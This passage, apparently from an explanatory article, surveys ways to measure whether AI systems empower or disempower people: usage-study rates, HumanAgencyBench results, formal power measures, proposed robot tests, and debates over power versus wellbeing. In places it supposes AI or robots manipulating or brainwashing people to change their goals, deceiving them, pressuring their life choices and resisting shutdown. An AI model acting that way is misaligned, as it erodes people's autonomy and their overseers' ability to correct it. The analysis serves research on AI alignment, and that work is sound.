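| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health | About 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

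The second and third figures are probably too low. They include only users who revealed the effect in the same conversation, and most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them. The filter also removed about one in ten of the conversations it should have kept. The rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people were affected.

The larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's in over 95% of cases, but a rater who always answered "mild" would also be within one step for every conversation that wasn't severe. Anthropic also used its own models to rate conversations with its own assistant. The rating instructions are public, but the conversations are private, so outsiders can't check the figures.

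Anyone can run a benchmark. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and an automated process selected 500 varied ones. Another language model graded each of the tested models' replies by deducting points from ten.

| Behaviour | What costs points | Average score |
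|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Guessing essential information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Steering the user away from an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Ignoring a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Making a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Giving the answer when the user asked only for guidance | 33.5% |
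| Maintaining social boundaries | Agreeing to be the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer's models did best on every measure. Anthropic's models did best at leaving important decisions to the user and worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. The automatic grader's agreement with the average human grade was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. People evidently disagree about what supports agency, so the scores depend heavily on the benchmark's assumptions. Someone who asks an assistant to make a decision and gets a refusal might not feel they have gained any power. Sturgeon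 and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as a target. Each test is also a single message from an imaginary user, so the benchmark can't measure whether people achieve their goals.

### Measuring a whole society

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that counting how many people use AI is a flawed way to track disempowerment across a society, because the count doesn't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If every programmer has an AI system write their code, they may have more control over their software than before, or less. The post suggests interviewing users, asking people whether they feel disempowered, and testing whether they can predict what a system will do. It also suggests sending human overseers AI decisions that they ought to reject, to find out whether they approve everything.

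Asking people how they feel is probably the weakest of these methods, because many users in the study by Sharma and colleagues kept their distorted beliefs. Testing overseers gives a much clearer result. Suppose officials review an AI system's welfare benefit decisions, and an auditor inserts 50 that are obviously wrong. If the officials approve 45 of them, their review does very little to protect applicants. Even if they reject all 50, they might still miss up to about 6% of such errors in the long run.

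A commenter on the post points out that oversight can fail even after somebody notices the problem, because an institution fears liability or responds too slowly. The auditor should therefore also count how many of the rejected decisions the office corrects, and measure how long each correction takes.

### Comparing human and AI power

To find out whether power is moving from people to an AI system, an inspector has to measure the power of both in the same environment, for example with the method of Song and colleagues. Suppose a person tells a robot which of four rooms to open, and asks for each equally often. If the robot always obeys, the person's instruction carries 2 bits of information about which room opens, and the robot's action adds none. If the robot ignores the instruction and picks a room at random, the instruction carries 0 bits and the robot's action carries 2.

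But if the robot always opened the kitchen, both would have 0 bits, even though the robot alone decided what happened. The estimate covers only choices that vary in the log, so it misses control that an agent never uses or always uses the same way.

An extension of Turner and colleagues' POWER to two agents would include this kind of control. The inspector draws a random reward function for the person and works out how they would act without the robot, then draws one for the robot and finds its best response to that behaviour. The inspector repeats this many times and averages the results for each.

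For example, suppose a person and a robot are in a living room with four possible settings for light and music, and whoever holds the remote control chooses the one they prefer. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the holder's average reward is 4/5 and the other's is 1/2. The person therefore loses power when the robot takes the remote, even though the robot's goals aren't opposed to theirs. If the person and the robot always have the same reward function, both average 4/5 whoever holds the remote.

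The result therefore depends on how closely we assume the robot's goals match the person's, and the real match is hard to know for an actual AI system. An inspector should at least include the case where the goals are independent. Fixing the person's behaviour first also ignores the person's ability to adapt to the robot, which is reasonable only if the robot learns much faster than the person does.

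### Five tests for a designer

The following tests directly check whether people around a robot can still attain their goals, which none of the methods above does. The tests use goals assigned by an outsider and include a comparison group without the robot. The outsider should also decide in advance how large a difference between the groups counts as failure.

1. Vary the goal set. The outsider writes 200 goals, gives 100 to the robot and keeps the rest secret. The robot fails if people attain more of the listed goals than the comparison group but fewer of the secret ones. This would happen if it removed the boiler because no listed goal mentioned warmth. It also fails if it opens a different door after someone has only reworded the goals or split them into smaller ones.
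2. Vary the assumed human accuracy. The robot makes a plan using one value of *β_h*, and the designer recalculates the result for every other plausible value. The plan fails if any of them leaves people with less power than if the robot had done nothing. If values from 2 to 5 are plausible, the menu of 50 options fails. A menu of 19 only just passes, since a person with a *β_h* of 2 would have 0.69 bits instead of 0.63.
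3. Add a bystander. Someone who isn't using the robot pursues their own goals nearby, preferably in a building with a narrow hallway, where Yang and colleagues found that assistants did harm. The robot fails if the bystander attains fewer goals than without it, however much the user gains. Small losses are hard to detect. It takes about 700 attempts with the robot and 700 without it to reliably notice a fall from 90% to 85%.
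4. Remove the agent. After several weeks, someone switches the robot off and its users try to attain goals without it. If they attained 90% with the robot but now attain 45%, while people who never had it attain 60%, the robot has made them dependent and fails. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't always matter, as when someone with GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. The goals should therefore be ones that people would still need to attain if the robot broke down. A robot that tries to prevent the shutdown has already failed.
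5. Compare predicted with observed goal attainment. Before each attempt, the robot records how likely it thinks the person is to succeed. It fails if people succeed clearly less often than it predicted, or if its estimate of their power rises while their success rate falls. Large errors show up quickly. About 20 attempts are usually enough to distinguish a success rate of 71% from a predicted 98%.

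In the last test, the inspector can overestimate a person's power when converting success rates into bits. A person with a 50% chance of attaining each of four goals has 0 bits of power at *ζ* = 2. But if they try each goal only once, the inspector will typically see two successes and calculate 1 bit, because squaring a success rate of 1 or 0 doesn't change it. To avoid this, the person has to try each goal several times, and the inspector replaces the squared success rate with the share of pairs of attempts in which both succeeded.

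A robot can also pass the last test because its predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, it may leave the study locked because it expects nobody to get in. Heitzig and Potham mention counterfactual questions as a possible remedy. An inspector can test for self-fulfilling predictions by unlocking the door in a random tenth of the trials, whatever the robot had planned. The robot fails if people then get into the study much more often than it predicted they would with the door unlocked.

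## Whether more power means more wellbeing

A robot could pass all five tests without making anyone's life better. People who connect power with wellbeing may be making any of three claims:

- Power causes wellbeing. People with more options tend to live better, which surveys and experiments can check.
- Power is part of wellbeing. A life in which someone else makes every decision is worse for it, even if the decisions are good.
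- People are owed power whatever it does for their wellbeing. For example, an adult may refuse a treatment that would help them.

If only the first claim is true, a robot should stop adding options once they stop helping. If the second is true, the robot also has to protect the other parts of a good life. The third fits a constraint better than a quantity to maximise, since people can have a right to decide without having a right to as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham note that a duty to empower people can rest on consequences, duties or virtue, and don't choose between them.

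### The capability approach

Amartya Sen's capability approach judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could eat more. If the robot's model is right, the formula for attainment capability also distinguishes them, giving "being well fed" a high value for the person who fasts and zero for the person who starves.

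Sen focused on what people have reason to value, whereas individual power counts every goal on the list. He also distinguished people's wellbeing from their ability to pursue whatever matters to them. If a robot helps a doctor reach more patients at night, the doctor can attain more goals but sleeps less.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further and proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, friendship, play and control over one's surroundings. She argues that everyone should have at least a minimum of each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. Under individual power, it can. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with certainty, and five of them concern their health. Losing those five lowers their power by 0.07 bits, and gaining six new radio stations more than makes up for it. A designer could set a separate minimum for health,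 but this would break the axiom that it doesn't matter which goals a person can attain.

Sen declined to give a fixed list because he thought people should settle it by public discussion. In 2003 the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns suggested that whoever draws up a list should publish and defend it, justify their method, and begin with an ideal list before cutting it down to what they can measure. Asking a language model for possible goals skips most of these steps.

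London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the capability approach to AI. They hold that a beneficial system improves people's ability to advance their life plans and wellbeing while respecting their basic rights. They contrast this with unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. A single number for power doesn't reliably rule these out. As earlier examples showed, a robot can raise the number by deceiving two people in a hallway, and the number doesn't reflect control that the robot holds in reserve. Heitzig and Potham object that the capability approach needs an AI system with a deep understanding of meaning, and cite Robeyns on how hard it is to list the fundamental capabilities.

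### Surveys of freedom and experiments on choice

The World Values Survey asks people how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over their lives. In *Happiness, freedom and control*, Verme (2009) analysed answers from more than 260,000 people in 84 countries. Their answers predicted life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion did.

In the 2019 *World Happiness Report*, Helliwell, Huang and Wang compared countries using the share of people satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives. If this share is 90% in one country and 60% in another, and the two are alike in income, health, social support and a few other respects, their analysis predicts that life satisfaction will be about 0.35 points higher in the first, on a scale from 0 to 10. Tripling income per person goes with a difference of about the same size.

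These associations are strong, but they don't show that freedom causes satisfaction. Cheerful people may give higher ratings on both questions, and countries where people feel free differ from the rest in many other ways.

Experiments can establish causation, though mostly for small decisions. In the best-known one, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a shop with either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display attracted more people, but 3% of those who stopped at it bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Individual power can also be higher with the smaller display, since a person with a *β_h* of 2 has 0.50 bits with 24 options, less than half of what they have with six.

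The jam result was not typical. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Results varied widely between experiments, and having more options did harm in some and helped in others. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four factors that affect whether large menus do harm: how complicated the options are, how difficult the task is, how uncertain people are about their own preferences, and the aim of the choice, such as whether someone is buying or just browsing.

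A lower *β_h* could represent the first two conditions. Uncertain preferences don't fit the formula as well, because it always measures how well someone would do if they had a particular goal. A person facing 24 jams without wanting any particular one isn't making a mistake, so a more accurate *β_h* wouldn't describe their difficulty.

### Felt control is not measured power

The surveys measure how free people feel, while individual power estimates what they would attain, so one can change without the other. If a robot makes a bus route more reliable, a passenger's power rises immediately, but they may not feel any freer until they have used the route for a month. A button that does nothing can also make people feel in control, and Mitelut and colleagues warned that people can keep feeling in control after they have lost it.

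The survey results therefore weakly support building a robot that maximises individual power. They more directly support one that maximises people's feeling of control, but that would be a worse objective, because the robot could satisfy it with flattery and buttons that do nothing. A better study would give new abilities to a randomly chosen half of a group, count how many assigned goals each half achieves, and ask both halves about life satisfaction a year later.

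### Four cases where power and wellbeing conflict

#### Having a child

Myers and colleagues raise this case against their own method. A family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children.

Individual power has the same problem. Suppose a couple can attain 60 goals only if they have a child and 100 others only if they don't, and they always succeed at what they try. If we treat them as one person and ignore the child's own power, either choice lowers their power, from 7.3 bits while both paths are open to 5.9 bits if they have a child or 6.6 bits if they don't.

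The robot has a weak reason to leave the decision to the couple, which is that the 60 goals count for nothing if it prevents them from having a child. If the couple will decide at the next step and their decision is permanent, at *γ_r* = 0.99 the robot prefers to prevent a child if the chance of their having one is above 0.6%. At *γ_r* = 0.9 the threshold is 6%, so heavier discounting raises the threshold but doesn't solve the problem. Bounded rationality doesn't help either, because neither decision is a mistake. If the list had 150 goals for parents instead of 60, the robot would press the couple to have a child.

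Goal weights do help, because a robot that gives a weight of 0.9 to the goals that need a child has a strong reason not to interfere. But the weight has to reflect what this couple wants. If it were based on what most people want, the robot would put the same pressure on everyone who wants something else.

#### Promises and marriage

A commenter on Cannell's post about empowerment argues that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision even though this leaves them with fewer options. The commenter's examples are tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree.

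Discounting handles these temporary commitments quite well. The tourists can still attain their other goals after they surface, so at *γ_h* = 0.99 and *ζ* = 2, ten steps under water reduce their power by only 0.29 bits. A measure with a horizon of just a few steps would show a far greater loss.

Longer commitments can even raise individual power, because they change what other people do. Suppose Ana can attain ten goals alone, and eight more only if Ben helps, which he does one time in four. If she promises to stay for five years, she gives up four of the ten goals she can attain alone, but Ben then helps nine times out of ten. Her power rises from 3.4 to 3.6 bits.

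Ana's power would be higher still, at 4.0 bits, if she broke the promise after Ben could no longer withdraw. A robot that considered only Ana's power would help her break it. A robot that also counted Ben's power would have a reason to refuse if he lost enough power, but the promise itself would not be a reason.

Marriage is harder because many couples value the permanence as well as what it makes possible. With the extension by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, "staying married for forty years" can be a goal. But a couple reaches it only after the forty years, so if a step lasts one month and *γ_h* is 0.99, discounting reduces the capability of even a couple certain to stay together to 0.008. A large goal weight could compensate, if the robot knew how much the marriage mattered to them.

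#### Addiction

The strongest defence of the measure in this case is that it accounts for bounded rationality. Suppose a gambler can attain any of ten goals with certainty when the local casino is shut. When it is open, they end up there 60% of the time, whatever they set out to do. Channel-capacity empowerment rises from 3.3 to 3.5 bits when the casino opens, because it counts the casino as an eleventh option. Individual power falls from 3.3 to 1.4 bits, because the gambler's capability for each of the original ten goals drops to 0.4.

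In principle, the measure can also distinguish addiction from devotion. A pianist who practises all day could do something else if they wanted to, so their capabilities stay high, while an addict may be unable to stop. But the robot only observes that each person does the same thing every day, so it has to guess how they would behave with a different goal. If it wrongly concludes that the pianist couldn't stop, it has a reason to restrict their access to the piano.

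Weighting goals makes the problem worse if the robot learns the weights by watching. After seeing the gambler in the casino every night, it might give gambling a weight of 0.9 and everything else 0.1. The weighted sum is then 0.92 with the casino open and 0.10 with it shut, so the robot would help keep it open. Heavily discounting the future is also a risk, because a new habit may add an option for months before it starts to displace others.

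#### Handing over decisions

Some patients would rather have their doctor choose. Suppose a patient has eight possible treatments and never chooses wrongly, which gives them 3 bits of power. If "not having had to decide" also counts as a goal, a doctor who chooses without asking leaves the patient with two attained goals, or 1 bit. A patient who can either pick a treatment or leave it to the doctor has nine attainable goals, or 3.2 bits, so a robot that maximizes power would always ask.

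That suits most people, since anyone who wants to hand over the decision can. But it doesn't suit someone who finds it a burden to be asked, for example when a relative is dying and every answer seems terrible. Bounded rationality can lead the robot to take over the decision, but for the wrong reason. At *ζ* = 2, it would choose for any patient with a *β_h* below about 1.9, including those who badly want to choose for themselves. Discounting has little effect. Goal weights would solve the problem, and they are fairly easy to get in this case because people can say in advance which decisions they don't want to make.

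### Is power almost all people need?

Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a safe AI can serve people's values without a detailed model of them. He reasons that nearly every long-term goal requires the same things, such as health, knowledge, wealth and allies, so an AI that empowers people by giving them these things helps them pursue what they value.

In the comments he states this as a limit. As the discount factor *γ* approaches 1, the plan that maximises

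sum over *t* of *γ*^*t* × power at time *t*

becomes the same as the plan that maximises

sum over *t* of *γ*^*t* × value at time *t*.

His second argument comes from evolution. He estimates that people reproduce around 100 billion neural cycles after birth, which is too far ahead for a brain to plan for directly. People therefore evolved drives that build up power in the meantime, and he thinks these include curiosity, status-seeking and much of what people call fun. He accepts sex and reproduction as the main exceptions.

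He also cites grid-world experiments by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which an assistant tried to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it opened a door and moved aside so the other agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because entering a tunnel reduces the number of places an agent can reach quickly.

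#### Saving without spending

The limit obscures the difference between building up power and using it. Suppose a person has €1,000 in savings that grows by 5% a year, and cares only about how much they spend in total over 50 years. Their best plan is to save everything until the last year and then spend about €11,500. A plan that maximises their wealth also saves everything, but never spends it. The two plans are identical for the first 49 years, but the person gets what they value only from the spending in the last year.

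Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, raised this objection, and Byrnes (2022) develops it in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. Byrnes distinguishes power from the things people want it for, such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that maximises people's power has a reason to stop them from giving up power for these things, and to change them in advance so that they don't want to. Byrnes imagines an AI replacing people's feelings of trust and friendship with a system of automatic contracts that coordinates them better. This might make people more powerful, but he would still consider it a terrible outcome.

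Cannell concedes that power is a proxy only for the long-term part of human values, which is why his title says "almost". He would have the AI learn short-term values directly, which he expects to be much easier. In replies that Byrnes included in his post, Cannell also suggests giving the AI a deadline. If the AI maximises people's power in 2048, how they spend it in 2049 doesn't affect its objective. Byrnes agrees that this removes the specific problem he described.

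The deadline helps less than it seems to, because until 2048 the AI still gains from making people thriftier and more ambitious, and they will stay that way afterwards. Cannell's fuller answer combines a learned discount rate, learned short-term values and a cautious definition of who counts as the same person. Each is sensible, but together they reintroduce much of the value learning that power was supposed to replace.

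#### Influence without control

Another commenter describes an AI that forces a person to sit at a box. The box scrambles everything the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person has enormous influence but can't bring about anything they want.

Individual power handles this objection well. Suppose the box has four buttons with different outcomes, and the person doesn't know which is which. Channel-capacity empowerment is 2 bits, but individual power at *ζ* = 2 is −2 bits, the same as for someone who wanders into one of four rooms at random.

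The measure handles saving and spending less well. Suppose Ana has enough money for any one of ten trips. She has 3.3 bits of power before she books, and 0 bits after she has taken one trip and spent the money. If the robot stopped her from booking, she would not be capable of taking any of the trips, so it has to leave her free to go. The robot scores highest if she can go at any time but never does.

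#### A wish to die

A third commenter asks what such an AI would do if someone no longer wanted to live after a full life of 500 years. Cannell answers that an AI maximising only that person's power would never want them to give up. He considers this a point in its favour because he thinks people who want to die would nearly always rather have their suffering end, if that were possible. Another participant replies that several countries permit euthanasia and that it is sometimes the right choice. The definition of individual power doesn't settle this disagreement, and if the designer counts the dead as having 0 bits, the robot opposes every death, whatever the person's reasons.

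### Changing what people want

Steiner warns that an AI that aims to make people powerful would gradually erode the differences between their goals until they want only power, like rivers that all run into one ocean. In the same comment thread, Byrnes points out that an AI could spend a day either earning money for a person or brainwashing them into earning more for the rest of their life. He doesn't see how a formula for power would favour the first.

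Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would do better to earn the money itself. That is probably true of earning, but however much the AI earns, a person who doesn't want to spend money keeps more of it. The AI could also both earn the money and change what the person wants. Cannell's post describes steering people towards greater future power with "clever words" as fairly easy. He adds that the AI must keep a person's identity intact, since otherwise it would be empowering somebody else. Steiner answers that an AI searching for maximum power would work around this limit by looking for the most power-hungry version of the person that still passes as the original.

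Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power can't register a change in a person's actual goal, because the formula doesn't include that goal. If the robot talks Ana out of wanting to live on an island, her capability for living there stays the same.

Long-term power can reflect the consequences, however, because it depends on what people will actually do. Suppose Ana has 10 bits, and at each step there is a 1% chance that she moves to the island for good and has 5 bits from then on. At *γ_r* = 0.99, this future is worth the same as having 6 bits permanently. If the robot removes her wish to go, she keeps 10 bits. The measure therefore does not penalize the robot for changing what she wants, and it rewards the result.

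Whether the robot notices this opportunity depends on its model of human behaviour. If people in the model have each goal equally often no matter what anyone tells them, the robot predicts that persuasion will have no effect and doesn't try it. But Heitzig and Potham let behaviour depend on the robot's earlier actions, and a model learned from data would probably include the effect of persuasion.

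A robot that updates its goal weights also has an incentive to change what people want. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want to enter the kitchen, which is open, or the study, which is locked. The weighted sum is 0.5. Unlocking the study raises it to 1, and so does persuading her to want only the kitchen. The robot would do whichever was easier. Sen similarly argued that people who have lived with very little for a long time may learn to want less, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that they have enough. Equal weights that never change remove this incentive, which is perhaps the best argument for a goal-agnostic measure. The designer could also fix the weights at what people wanted before the robot arrived.

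Neither remedy affects the island case, where the robot gains from what Ana does, not from what it thinks she wants. To protect her wishes, a designer would need a separate rule about influence, which is hard to specify. A ban on all influence would rule out teaching, and even opening the study door, since someone who has never seen the study may come to love it. Allowing any change that people approve of afterwards would permit brainwashing, which can produce that approval. Requiring approval beforehand is safer, but people often can't judge in advance what they would come to care about.
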